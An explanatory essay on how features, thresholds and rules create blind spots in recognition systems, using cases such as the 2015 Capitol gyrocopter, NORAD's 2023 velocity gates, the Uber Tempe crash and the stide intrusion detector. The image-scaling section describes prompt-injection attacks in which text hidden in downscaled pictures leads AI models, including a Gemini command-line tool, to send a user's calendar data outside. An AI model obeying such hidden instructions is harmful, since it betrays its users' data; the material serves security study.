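# Blind spots in recognition systems: how features and thresholds create them, and how to find them

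## How features and thresholds decide what a system can detect

A recognition system uses a sensor and software to report whether something of a given kind is present, or which one it is. Examples include air-defence radar, pedestrian detectors in cars, passport gates that compare a face with a photograph, and programs that monitor a company's network for intruders. They all discard most of what reaches their sensors because most of it is irrelevant. A radar near a city picks up road traffic, rain and flocks of birds as well as aircraft, and an operator who had to look at all of it would find few of the aircraft.

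A system that filters out rain and birds can also filter out something it should have reported. Occasional misses without a pattern are scattered errors, but a system has a blind spot if it misses a whole kind of input that a person could describe in advance, such as aircraft that fly low and slowly. Some blind spots are accidents that nobody has noticed. Others result from choices that made sense at the time, and some attract people who want to get past the system.

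### From the sensor to the report

Old radars and new neural networks pass their input through roughly the same stages.

1. The sensor turns some part of the world into numbers. A radar sends out radio pulses and records the echoes. An object behind a hill returns no echo, and no later stage can make up for that.
2. Preprocessing tidies the numbers: it removes noise, shrinks a picture, averages over a second or two.
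3. The software computes features. A feature is a property of the input on which the system bases its decision, such as the speed of a moving echo. In a classical radar engineers choose the features; a neural network learns its own from examples.
4. From the features the software computes a score, a number for how strongly the input matches what the system looks for.
5. The software compares the score with a threshold, and reports a detection if the score reaches it.
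6. Rules settle what becomes of the detection: which kinds of object raise an alarm, how many detections in a row count as a track, how long the system waits before it alerts anyone.

Real systems are more complicated because they often have filters early in the chain, sometimes several in a row. But each filter has its own score and threshold, so the same reasoning applies. For example, a filter that drops everything below a certain speed uses speed as its score.

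Stages 2 to 5 fit on one line:

report if s(f(x)) ≥ t

Here x is the raw input from the sensor, f is the procedure that turns it into features, s is the function that turns the features into a score, and t is the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar's f gives the speed, altitude and echo strength of each moving object, that s is the speed alone, and that t is 80 knots. The radar reports a light aircraft flying at 100 knots but not a balloon drifting at 30. If t is 20 knots, it also reports the balloon, along with everything else in the sky that moves at 20 knots or more.

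A system of this kind can make two types of error. A miss (false negative) is a failure to report a case that it should have reported, and a false alarm (false positive) is a report of something that wasn't there. If f and s stay the same, lowering t can only add reports, so misses fall or stay level while false alarms rise or stay level. Someone has to measure how many false alarms are added for each miss avoided in each system.

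### Two inputs with the same features

Suppose two different inputs, x and x′, have identical features, so that f(x) = f(x′). The score depends only on the features, so s(f(x)) = s(f(x′)). Both scores therefore fall on the same side of the threshold t, and the system reports both inputs or neither.

This argument holds for any score function s and any threshold t. If a gyrocopter x and a flock of birds x′ have the same features, the designer can make the system report both or neither, but cannot make it report just one of them.

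A weaker version of the argument holds even though noisy measurements are almost never exactly equal. Suppose the speed, altitude and echo strength of gyrocopters vary from one sighting to the next, and those of bird flocks have the same distribution. Then at every threshold the system reports the same share of gyrocopters as of flocks, so a threshold that catches nine in ten gyrocopters also raises an alarm for nine in ten flocks. If the two distributions overlap only in part, a good threshold does better, but the amount of overlap limits how much better.

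The underlying principle is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot add to the information they hold about a question. *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information* (Soatto, 2008) applies the theorem to machine vision. The best decision based on features can match the expected error of the best decision based on the raw data, but cannot improve on it. Taken at face value, this implies that engineers should feed raw data straight into one big decision machine, yet Soatto remarks that people in the field "routinely torture the data" with filters, edge detectors and other such operations.

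They do this because most of what varies in the raw data has nothing to do with the question. Soatto uses "nuisances" for factors that change an image without changing the right answer, such as illumination, viewpoint, noise, or an object blocking the view, and holds that they account for almost all the complexity of visual data. Two pictures of the same face, one taken at noon and the other at dusk, may have almost no pixel values in common. Software that treated the two pictures as unrelated would need an example of every face in every light. So designers want invariance, which means that the output stays the same when the input changes in a particular way.

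Invariance means designing f so that f(x) = f(x′) for certain pairs of different inputs. This helps when x and x′ differ only in lighting, but it creates a blind spot when they differ in something that matters. For example, a program that ignores rotation when reading digits can handle a crooked scan but can't tell a 6 from a 9.

Soatto's ideal feature is unaffected by any nuisance and leaves the expected error unchanged. Such features exist for some nuisances, because the change is reversible and destroys no information. Occlusion and the rounding of a continuous scene into pixels are irreversible, so the ideal is out of reach for them, and in general no processing of data that a passive sensor has already gathered can recover what was lost. Moving the sensor sometimes can, for example when a camera travels around the obstacle or closer to the object. A feature can also be too invariant.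 Soatto notes that if a feature stays the same under every change of viewpoint, shape no longer distinguishes one object from another.

### Three levels of blind spot

When a system keeps missing some kind of object, it helps to ask how far the evidence got.

In a feature-level blind spot, the features do not carry the information needed for detection, so it never reaches the score and no threshold can recover it. Fixing the blind spot requires a new feature, preprocessing that discards less information, or a different sensor.

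In a threshold-level blind spot, the evidence contributes to the score, but the result falls below the threshold or outside a filter. Changing a setting can be enough to fix this, but it later leads to more false alarms, which people spend hours handling.

A system can also detect an object and then discard or ignore the result because of a rule applied after detection. This is a rule-level blind spot. For example, an airfield camera's software might detect a deer on the runway with a high score but raise no alarm, because the list of things that trigger one contains only people and vehicles. Someone has to edit the list, since a better camera would still raise no alarm.

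An operator who lowers the threshold to fix a feature-level blind spot gets many false alarms for each miss removed, and one who buys a new radar to fix a threshold-level blind spot spends money on a problem that changing a setting would have solved. If a recording of the missed input exists, the operator can run a rough test to tell which kind of blind spot caused the miss. The first step is to check the log for a detection that a rule discarded. If there is none, the operator reruns the recording with a lower threshold. If the missed object appears and most of the clutter stays out, the threshold was at fault. If the object appears only with all the clutter, the features were at fault.

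Two episodes in the defence of North American airspace show how this sorting works on real evidence, and how untidy it can get.

### The gyrocopter at the Capitol, 2015

On 15 April 2015 Douglas Hughes, a postal worker from Florida, took off from Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, in a gyrocopter, an ultralight aircraft with a propeller for thrust and an unpowered rotor for lift. He wanted to deliver letters about campaign finance to Congress. A little over an hour later he landed on the west lawn of the US Capitol after crossing about 30 miles of restricted airspace. After the attacks of September 2001, the government set up a network of radars, cameras and other sensors that monitors this airspace around the clock.

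Admiral William E. Gortney commanded NORAD, the joint air-defence command of the United States and Canada. His written statement to Congress, *Statement of Admiral William E. Gortney* (Gortney, 2015), says that several of the network's sensors detected the gyrocopter as it approached, but that the way it flew "fell below the threshold" for telling an aircraft apart from birds, weather, terrain and other slow objects. He told the House Oversight Committee (2015) in person that the system works only down to a certain speed and size. A single-seat aeroplane the size of a Cessna or smaller would probably have shown up.

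*Statement of Michael P. Huerta* (Huerta, 2015) explains why the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, filters radar data even around Washington, the most closely guarded airspace in the country. Aircraft there must carry a transponder, a device that broadcasts the aircraft's type, speed, direction and altitude. Anything without one appears on a controller's screen as a small dot, and there are typically many dots, including birds, weather, cars on nearby roads and the occasional kite. Controllers could not pick out the aircraft they are supposed to keep apart if they had to work with all the dots, so the FAA filters out the vast majority. It also sends the unfiltered feed in real time to the Department of Defense and several other agencies, each of which applies its own filters.

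So the gyrocopter's flight passed through several recognition systems that shared a sensor. Its absence from the screen was arguably not a miss for the FAA's controllers, because their job is to separate aircraft, and Huerta told the House Oversight Committee that the small things the filters remove do not threaten aviation safety. It was clearly a miss for NORAD, since Gortney said that detecting the gyrocopter had been his job.

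Gortney's testimony uses "detect" in two senses. In writing, he said that sensors detected the gyrocopter. At the hearing, he said that there had been no chance to shoot it down because "we did not have a detection". Both statements can be true, because the sensors registered echoes that the system did not go on to report as an aircraft.

Several statements suggest that a lower threshold would not have solved the problem, although Gortney's written sentence, which names a threshold, can be read as implying that it would. At the same hearing, he said that an aircraft of this size, speed and altitude has the same characteristics on radar as flocks of birds. Huerta wrote that "all available information" about the slow, irregular symbol made it indistinguishable from the tracks of things that are not aircraft. The staff of the Senate's homeland security committee, in a 2015 report published by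 Senator Ron Johnson's office, added that even a trained radar tracker could not have told the gyrocopter from a flock of birds or a weather pattern. The staff got this from the FAA and other agencies, so it is not independent confirmation, and an agency that has just missed something has a motive for calling it impossible to see. If these descriptions are right, the case comes close to f(x) = f(x′), and a lower threshold would have shown the birds along with the gyrocopter.

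An FAA analyst did find the flight afterwards, which complicates that reading. In the unfiltered recordings, the analyst identified a slow-moving dot that travelled from Gettysburg toward the Capitol and vanished at about the time of the landing. The radar data must therefore have contained something that distinguished the dot from a flock of birds, apparently its whole path. But the analyst knew where the flight had started, roughly when, and where it had ended. People watching live knew none of this, and the dot came and went, which the Senate staff attributed to changes in the gyrocopter's altitude. A feature that followed faint dots over an hour might have raised suspicion earlier. It is hard to tell from public information whether gaps in the track would have made that feature useless, because Gortney kept the technical details for a closed session.

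The defence network's blind spot looks mostly feature-level, although the official statement uses the word "threshold". The commander's testimony also suggests this. He told the committee that operators already adjusted their filters to the day's conditions to pick up the smallest real target they could, so changing the settings further would probably have gained little. He wanted a new sensor, and gave the example of JLENS, a surveillance system carried by balloons that was then being tested in Maryland and was not yet connected to the network.

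The first identification also came from a different kind of sensor, the human eye. At about 1:20 pm, three minutes before the landing, a Park Police officer near the Lincoln Memorial saw an aircraft roughly 100 feet above the ground and called it in. At that distance, a person can easily tell a gyrocopter from a flock of birds.

A rule-level failure seems unlikely, at least inside the radar system, because there was no detection for a rule to discard. The Senate staff did find that warnings elsewhere had failed to reach the right people. A reporter phoned the Secret Service at 1:00 pm to ask whether Hughes had a permit to land at the Capitol, and the employee who took the call referred the reporter to the Capitol Police without checking with the agency's airspace branch.

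### NORAD's velocity gates, 2023

In early February 2023, a US aircraft shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States. Within about a week, US fighters shot down three more objects on three consecutive days, over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. General Glen VanHerck, then the commander of NORAD, could not remember the command ever having shot at anything over US territory before, and reporters wanted to know why so many objects had suddenly appeared.

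He explained this at a briefing on 12 February, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). He said radar operators set "velocity gates that allow us to filter out low-speed clutter", since a radar that displayed everything from a standstill upward would show much more. They can also filter by altitude. NORAD had adjusted some of the gates after the balloon, and he thought this was why it was detecting more objects.

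In the formula, speed is the score and the edge of the gate is t. VanHerck gave no figure for the old setting. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general and former director of operations at NORAD, suggested 80 knots in an interview with Nawaz, Sagalyn and colleagues of PBS NewsHour, but this was a guess, given as an example. Any similar value would have the same effect, because a balloon moves at the speed of the wind, and operators looking for aircraft and cruise missiles at hundreds of miles an hour had no reason to keep such slow returns.

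This is about as clear an example of a threshold-level blind spot as the public record of air defence is likely to offer. The command changed a setting on radars it already had, and objects appeared. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and more than one thing changed. In the same answer, VanHerck also mentioned "a heightened alert to look for this information". Melissa Dalton, the assistant secretary of defense who briefed alongside him, said only that the radar changes "may at least partly explain" the increase. According to DefenseScoop's *NORAD adjusts radar ‘gates’ to sharpen detection of anomalous objects* (2023), National Security Council spokesman John Kirby gave both reasons at the White House the next day, saying that the command had modified its filters to look for small, slow objects at high altitude and that "we're looking for more".

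None of these officials said how much of the rise came from the gates and how much from the extra attention. To separate the two, NORAD could have run January's radar recordings through February's gates and counted the new tracks. VanHerck said his command would search old data for objects like the last three. It had already reconstructed some earlier Chinese balloon flights that NORAD had failed to detect at the time, according to VanHerck's remarks in the Washington Examiner's *Probing the gap*. If that reconstruction had come from radar recordings, it would be good evidence that thresholds caused the misses. But Dalton attributed the later understanding of those flights to intelligence, so the reconstruction does not settle whether the old radar data contained them.

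Besides the gates, the objects' weak echoes made them hard to detect. VanHerck described all three as very small, with a very low radar cross-section, a measure of how large something appears to a radar. Radar tracked the last one only intermittently, even after the gates were adjusted. On the afternoon of 11 February NORAD picked up a contact about 70 miles north of the US border. F-15 fighters found nothing, and around sunset the radar operators lost the track. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object, and a fighter shot it down over Lake Huron the next day. Opening a gate lets a faint echo through but does not strengthen it, so when an object keeps dropping out of the data, the problem lies partly with the sensor.

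Wider gates can also produce more false alarms. Paul Fetkowitz, whose company supplies weather balloons to the US government, told PBS that some 300 balloons are in the air over the country on any given day, and guessed that the three objects were research devices. Clancy said he could be right but had doubts, because some of the objects had stayed up for days, while most weather balloons come down soon after launch. At the time of the briefing, nobody knew what the objects were. If Fetkowitz was right, the wider gates had worked as intended, but the air force had fired its missiles in response to false alarms.

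One reporter asked why the command had not changed the gates earlier, given that the administration had briefed Congress on Chinese balloons the previous August. VanHerck replied that there had not seemed to be a need, and that the command had learned from the balloon itself how slow such a target could be. NORAD could hardly have learned this sooner from its own screens, because the gates filtered out slow objects.

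## Listing what each stage of a system discards

A reviewer can start looking for blind spots by reading the system's documents and settings, from the sensor to the final rule, and listing what each stage discards. NORAD learned from a balloon what its speed filter was removing, but the operators had set that filter themselves. If they had written down that it dropped everything below a certain speed, they could have asked what flies that slowly.

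The reviewer asks the same questions at every stage:

- What does it keep?
- What does it drop, and why?
- Which real objects or events could hide in the part that it drops?
- What test would show whether they do?

The sheet should record the reason for dropping something, because reasons go out of date and a missing reason may mean that nobody made a decision. Naming the real objects a stage would miss takes more thought, but it makes the sheet useful to people who don't write software. For example, "cannot see a balloon" is much more useful to a commander than "drops returns below 80 knots".

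### Where the sensor is not looking

On 22 January 2025 a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student and wounded another before shooting himself. Software from a company called Omnilert was searching the school's live security video for visible guns that morning, but it did not detect the pistol.

An Omnilert vice president told Undark, for its article *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, that there were cameras at the location, but that the gun "was not brandished within the field of view of cameras running visual gun detection". A school can have cameras that record video without passing it to the detection software, and he said the company now advises schools to turn detection on for every eligible camera where feasible. His statements suggest, though he did not say so, that some of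 Antioch's cameras were not running detection.

If one of those cameras had the gun in view, turning on detection might have been enough; otherwise, the school needed another camera. News reports cited by Undark say the gun was not visible from the cameras' locations, which suggests the second explanation. But the public account does not settle the question, and it comes largely from the vendor, whose software looks better if no camera had the gun in view.

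A reviewer could look for both gaps by marking on a floor plan what each camera covers, whether the software receives its video, and how large a pistol would appear at the far end of the room. The reviewer should also note on the plan that the system needs a visible gun, so it can't detect a pistol in a bag. Critics of the school's security, including a former school board member, said that metal detectors would probably have found the gun. A metal detector can sense a gun through cloth, but only at the door where it stands. The software would also have little time to help if a gun came into view only when the shooting started, since the student fired ten shots within 17 seconds.

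### Shrinking a picture

Many image-recognition networks accept pictures of only one size, so software has to resize the camera's pictures. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, examined nine popular networks and found that all of them had a fixed input size. NVIDIA's sample driving models took pictures of 200 by 66 pixels. The cameras it recommended produced pictures of up to 1928 by 1208 pixels, so software had to reduce up to about 2.3 million pixels to 13,200.

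The simplest way to shrink a picture is nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies single pixels from a regular grid and discards the rest. If a photograph measures 896 by 896 pixels and the network takes 224 by 224, the software keeps one pixel from each 4 by 4 block. The result depends on only 50,176 of the photograph's 802,816 pixels, or 6.25%. The other 752,640 could take any value without changing what the network receives. Two photographs that match at the sampled pixels therefore have f(x) = f(x′), however different they look to a person.

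The grid can miss ordinary objects too. The software skips three columns in four, so an upright cable one pixel wide is missed if it lies in a skipped column.

Other methods blend several neighbouring pixels into each new one. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived a limit on the share of pixels that count. If both sides shrink by a factor β, and the blending window is σ pixels wide, then the share r satisfies

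r ≤ (σ/β)²

With β = 4, a window one pixel wide covers the 6.25% of the picture given above, a window of two covers 25%, and a window of four can cover the whole picture. A fixed window wide enough for one photograph can be too narrow for a larger one. At β = 16, for example, a window of four covers only 6.25%.

Quiring and colleagues inspected three image libraries. Two of them, OpenCV and TensorFlow, fixed the window at one, two or four pixels for the most common scaling methods, regardless of the shrink factor. The third, Pillow, widened the window as the factor grew, except in nearest-neighbour scaling.

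Someone who knows which pixels a scaling method uses can alter only those, so that a person sees one picture and the network receives another. Xiao and colleagues found that nearly all the default scaling methods in three leading neural-network frameworks allowed this. They also tested cloud services that keep their preprocessing secret. One picture looked like a sheep to a person, but Baidu's service labelled it a grey wolf, with a score of 0.94. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft, Aliyun and Tencent.

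Quiring and colleagues showed manipulated pictures to 36 people. When the shrink factor exceeded 5, participants missed the manipulation in most of the pictures made for OpenCV and TensorFlow. They always spotted it in pictures made for Pillow, which blends pixels over wider windows.

Averaging all the pixels in a block removes the weakness because every pixel counts equally. In a 4-by-4 block, changing one pixel from black to white raises its brightness by 255 but raises the average by only about 16. An attacker who wants to turn a dark block light therefore has to repaint most of it. Quiring and colleagues designed attacks against averaging that could still force the output they wanted, but these attacks visibly overwrote the original picture every time.

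Averaging keeps the thin cable in the small picture, but at a quarter of its original contrast, so it may still score below the threshold. Quiring and colleagues warn that averaging can blur away structure that a network needs to recognise an object.

Commercial products still had this weakness in 2025. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates it in the AI service Genspark and in several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant. The pictures it describes contain text that becomes readable only after shrinking, and a language model that accepts pictures may treat that text as an instruction. In one demonstration, Gemini's command-line tool sent a user's calendar data to an outside address, partly because a setting let it act without asking for confirmation. Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed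 the full-size picture, so the user could not see what the model had received.

Trail of Bits doubts that a safer scaling method is enough. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the exact picture the model gets. Averaging addresses a partly different problem: text that appears because the scaler skips pixels. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generated textured scenes whose coarse pattern becomes readable text when the picture is small. This text does not depend on skipped pixels, so averaging would probably leave it readable.

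When Zhao and colleagues shrank those scenes from 512 to 64 pixels a side, they worked in 58.75% of cases, averaged over four commercial models, compared with 5.60% at 336 pixels a side. A case counted only if the model could not read the text at full size. When the researchers put the pictures on web pages for AI agents to browse, the hidden text changed what the agents did in only about 4% of cases. The researchers shrank the pictures themselves as a stress test, so their results do not show that any vendor shrinks pictures that far. *Chameleon* (2025) reports a higher rate, 84.5% over a range of scaling factors, but for only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and with software that kept adjusting the pictures in response to the model's answers.

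The useful entries for the review sheet are the input size, the scaling method, and the library with its version number. A simple test is to feed in a chart of lines of known width and look at the scaled picture.

### Speech features without phase

Speech recognisers have traditionally used a front end that engineers designed long before neural networks replaced the other parts. A common version takes sound recorded at 16,000 samples a second. Every 10 milliseconds, it splits a window of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, into frequencies. Each frequency has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the point in its cycle where the window begins). The front end discards the phases and keeps the amplitudes, which it merges into perhaps 80 bands and converts to logarithms.

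Engineers had good reason to discard phase. It changes when the window starts a millisecond later or the speaker steps back from the microphone, and neither changes the word. Soatto would call it a nuisance. Flipping the sign of every sample in a recording demonstrates the loss. All the amplitudes stay the same, so the features are identical, and a listener would hardly ever notice the difference either.

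Problems arise when someone reuses the front end for another job. Suppose a security system has two microphones 20 centimetres apart and should report which direction a shout came from. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second, so it reaches one microphone at most 0.58 milliseconds, or about nine samples, before the other. Within a 25-millisecond window, that delay changes the phase but barely changes the amplitudes, so a system that receives only the standard features has lost most of its evidence about direction.

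Dropping phase loses less information than it might seem to, because the windows overlap and neighbouring amplitudes constrain what the original wave could have been. Merging frequencies into bands also discards detail, so a reviewer should list the two steps separately and ask whether the new task needs what each one drops. An attacker might ask the same question. The abstract of the Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) lists audio transformations among the preprocessing steps that could carry hidden instructions, though it does not single out phase.

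### The crash in Tempe

A system can also lose an object after detecting it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's decisions in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures among the contributing factors.

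The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software sorted detected objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It then predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as standing still. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

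The NTSB timeline shows how these rules worked together.

| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar made the first detection; no predicted path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Standing still after each switch; moving along the left lane when the label held |
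| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; declared an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

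The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision. Under Uber's limits on automatic braking, it needed about 42 metres to stop. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the collision, only about 22 metres remained.

Then the delay took effect. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking force faster than a set rate, the software waited one second before responding. During that second, it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. It did not alert her when the second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If the allowed braking could no longer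 prevent the crash after the delay, the car was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake as hard as allowed to soften the impact.

The car itself could brake harder. Tempe police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At that rate, it would have stopped in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at far less than 39 mph.

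How the software handled jaywalkers is less clear, because the NTSB describes the gap in two ways. In one passage, it says that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written before the final report, likewise said that the software could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks. But in its analysis, the NTSB says that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but never assigned them the goal of crossing there. It could still have predicted such a path from a person's speed, provided that the label "pedestrian" did not change. The analysis is the more detailed account, but it does not explain why the software assigned the wrong labels.

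Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, which jaywalked in some scenarios, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. A reviewer who compared the training material with the software design would have found that the training covered jaywalking but the design did not include it among pedestrians' possible goals. The gap remained even after Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

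### The sheet for the Tempe car

The table below is the review sheet filled in for this car. The design facts come from the NTSB. The objects the car could miss and the tests are examples of what a reviewer might have added.

| Stage | Keeps | Drops | Why | What could hide | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Lidar returns to just over 100 m; radar echoes to 180 m in a narrow beam; camera images | Anything out of range or behind another object | Physical limits | A child stepping out from behind a van | Place dummies at marked distances and angles, by day and night |
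| Preprocessing | Lidar and radar data after processing in the sensor units | Not public | Not public | Unknown; perhaps thin or dark objects | Compare raw and processed recordings of the same dummy |
| Class list | Vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, other | Finer distinctions | Not stated | A person pushing a bicycle; a wheelchair user | Move each across the road and count label changes |
| Typical goals | The usual direction of travel for a class | Crossing away from a crosswalk; any movement by "other" | Not stated | A jaywalker | Have a dummy cross far from a crosswalk |
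| Tracking | Earlier positions while the label holds | All earlier positions when the label changes | Not stated | Any moving object with an unstable label | Replay a recording, force a label change and compare the predicted paths |
| Emergency braking | Braking up to 7 m/s², after a one-second wait if the hazard needs more | Harder braking; hard braking only to soften a crash | False alarms, for the wait | Any hazard that the software recognises late | Bring a dummy into the lane at short notice and measure the delay and impact speed |
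| Backup | The human operator | Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking | Radar interference; conflicting brake commands | Whatever Uber's software misses while the operator looks away | Repeat the trials with the Volvo system on |

The entries for the class list, goals, tracking and emergency delay all describe rule-level blind spots, and each looks tolerable on its own. An unstable label and a lost record of where the object has been each do limited harm without the other. Both occurred in Herzberg's case, so a reviewer should also read down the table and ask what happens when one object meets several of these conditions at once.

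After the crash, Uber changed most of these entries. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would jaywalk. Uber removed the one-second wait, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and left Volvo's safety system on. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation tested the new version as a whole, so it cannot show how much each change contributed.

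The evidence for the backup row is more specific. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which favours its product. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, replicated the crash conditions on a closed course with a dummy and a standard car of the same model. That car also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

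The table looks more useful in hindsight than it would have been in early 2018. A reviewer then would have filled many more rows, most of them harmless, and nothing in the table would have shown which were fatal. Uber would have had to rank the rows, and people crossing a city street should have come near the top.

### Secret designs and learned features

Outsiders can sometimes recover part of a design that a vendor refuses to share. Xiao and colleagues worked out the hidden scaling steps of cloud services by sending them test images, and Trail of Bits did so with checkerboards, circles and slanted edges, which leave different traces under different scaling methods. This works because only a few scaling methods are in common use. An unusual tracking rule is much harder to guess from outside, because the tester has to think of the situation that triggers it.

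Marketing claims can't replace the design as a source for this list. In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife past Evolv's AI-based entry scanners and, according to police, later stabbed a classmate. The US Federal Trade Commission cited the case when it alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised its scanners' ability to detect weapons. A 2024 settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims, Undark reports. If a vendor says only that its product detects weapons, the reviewer still doesn't know what to list under "drops".

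Even complete documents describe how the system is supposed to run. A drawing of a school's cameras does not show whether a technician turned on detection for each one, so the reviewer also needs the live system's settings.

Listing what learned features discard is harder, because nobody wrote it down. Quiring and colleagues could analyse image scaling completely because its structure is simple and well defined, and they contrast it with the complexity of deep neural networks. A network's files contain millions of numbers or more, and reading them does not reveal that the network overlooks, say, people on crutches.

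Training documents still help, because they can show which objects the examples included and which changes the engineers taught the network to ignore. Engineers often train on altered copies of each picture, with the colours shifted or left and right swapped, so that the network learns to give the same answer for all of them. A reviewer can list each alteration on the sheet as a designed invariance, and should query the colour shifts if the system has to read traffic lights. The list will be incomplete, since a network can also learn to ignore things that no engineer chose.

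In 2018, a reviewer with Uber's full design could have seen that the system erased an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. But discovering that the label would change repeatedly for a woman pushing a bicycle required putting someone with a bicycle in front of the sensors.

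## Mapping blind regions with planted cases and controlled trials

A dummy with a bicycle on a closed track is a planted case because the tester staged it and knows the right answer in advance. Daily operation rarely provides cases with known answers. If an intruder gets past a detector, nothing appears in the log, just as if nobody had tried.

One planted case shows only how the system handles that case. To find out how far a failure extends, the tester changes one factor at a time, such as the lighting or the object's size. With enough runs, the results form a map of the conditions in which the system works or fails.

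### An intrusion detector with a fixed window

A running program constantly makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or connect to another machine. Programs repeat the same operations, so their calls tend to come in familiar orders. An attacker who takes over a program may make it issue calls in an order it never normally uses. Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues at the University of New Mexico used this idea to build an intrusion detector called stide (short for "sequence time-delay embedding"), which works in three steps.

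1. During normal operation, stide slides a window of fixed length along the program's calls and stores every sequence that appears in the window.
2. During monitoring, it slides the same window along the new calls. A sequence scores 0 if an identical one is in the store and 1 if not.
3. It adds up the mismatches over a stretch of recent windows, for example the last 20, and uses the total to judge how abnormal the program's behaviour is.

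Forrest's group found that the window had to cover at least six calls to detect every intrusion in their data. Other researchers adopted the number, though nobody knew why it worked. Another team was somewhat surprised to find that a window of two did just as well on different data. In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion (2002) set out to explain the number and, in doing so, mapped the detector's blind region.

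The explanation depends on the minimal foreign sequence. A sequence is foreign if it never occurs in the record of normal behaviour, and a foreign sequence is minimal if every shorter run of consecutive calls inside it does occur there. For example, if the normal trace is A B B A A and the program under attack produces A B A, then A B A is a minimal foreign sequence, because A B and B A both occur in the normal trace but A B A does not.

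| Window length | Stored from the normal trace | Found in the test trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AB, BB, BA, AA | AB, BA | No mismatch |
| 3 | ABB, BBA, BAA | ABA | One mismatch |

ABA is a minimal foreign sequence of length three. It never occurs in the normal trace, but its shorter parts, A, B, AB and BA, all do. With a window of two, stide compares only pairs. The normal trace contains all four possible pairs, so stide cannot raise an alarm on the test trace or on any other sequence of As and Bs.

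This is a feature-level blind spot. The third step cannot help because there are no mismatches to add up, so Tan and Maxion left it out of their experiment. Unusually, an operator can fix the features by setting a longer window and rebuilding the store.

### Planting the anomalies

Tan and Maxion wanted to vary only the length of the anomaly and the length of the window. They generated a training stream of a million elements from eight symbols. About 98% of it repeated the numbers 1 to 8 in order, and the rest included some rare sequences, which they defined as those making up at most 0.5% of the data. The test stream, also a million elements long, repeated 1 to 8 throughout, so nothing in the background could set off an alarm. They then planted a single minimal foreign sequence in it, assembled from rare pieces.

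The hard part was planting the anomaly without creating a foreign sequence at its boundaries. As the window slides onto the anomaly, it covers some of the background too, and the combination can be a foreign sequence. A detector that responded to that sequence would get credit for finding the anomaly. The researchers therefore checked that every sequence spanning either boundary also occurred in the training data, and if one did not, they discarded the anomaly and made another. They admit that this "remains somewhat of an art".

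They planted anomalies of eight lengths, from 2 to 9, and tried each with 14 window lengths, from 2 to 15, for a total of 112 test streams. They ran stide on each stream and, for comparison, a Markov detector, which uses the training data to estimate how likely each element is given the ones just before it. They counted a hit if a detector gave its strongest response at any position where the window overlapped the anomaly.

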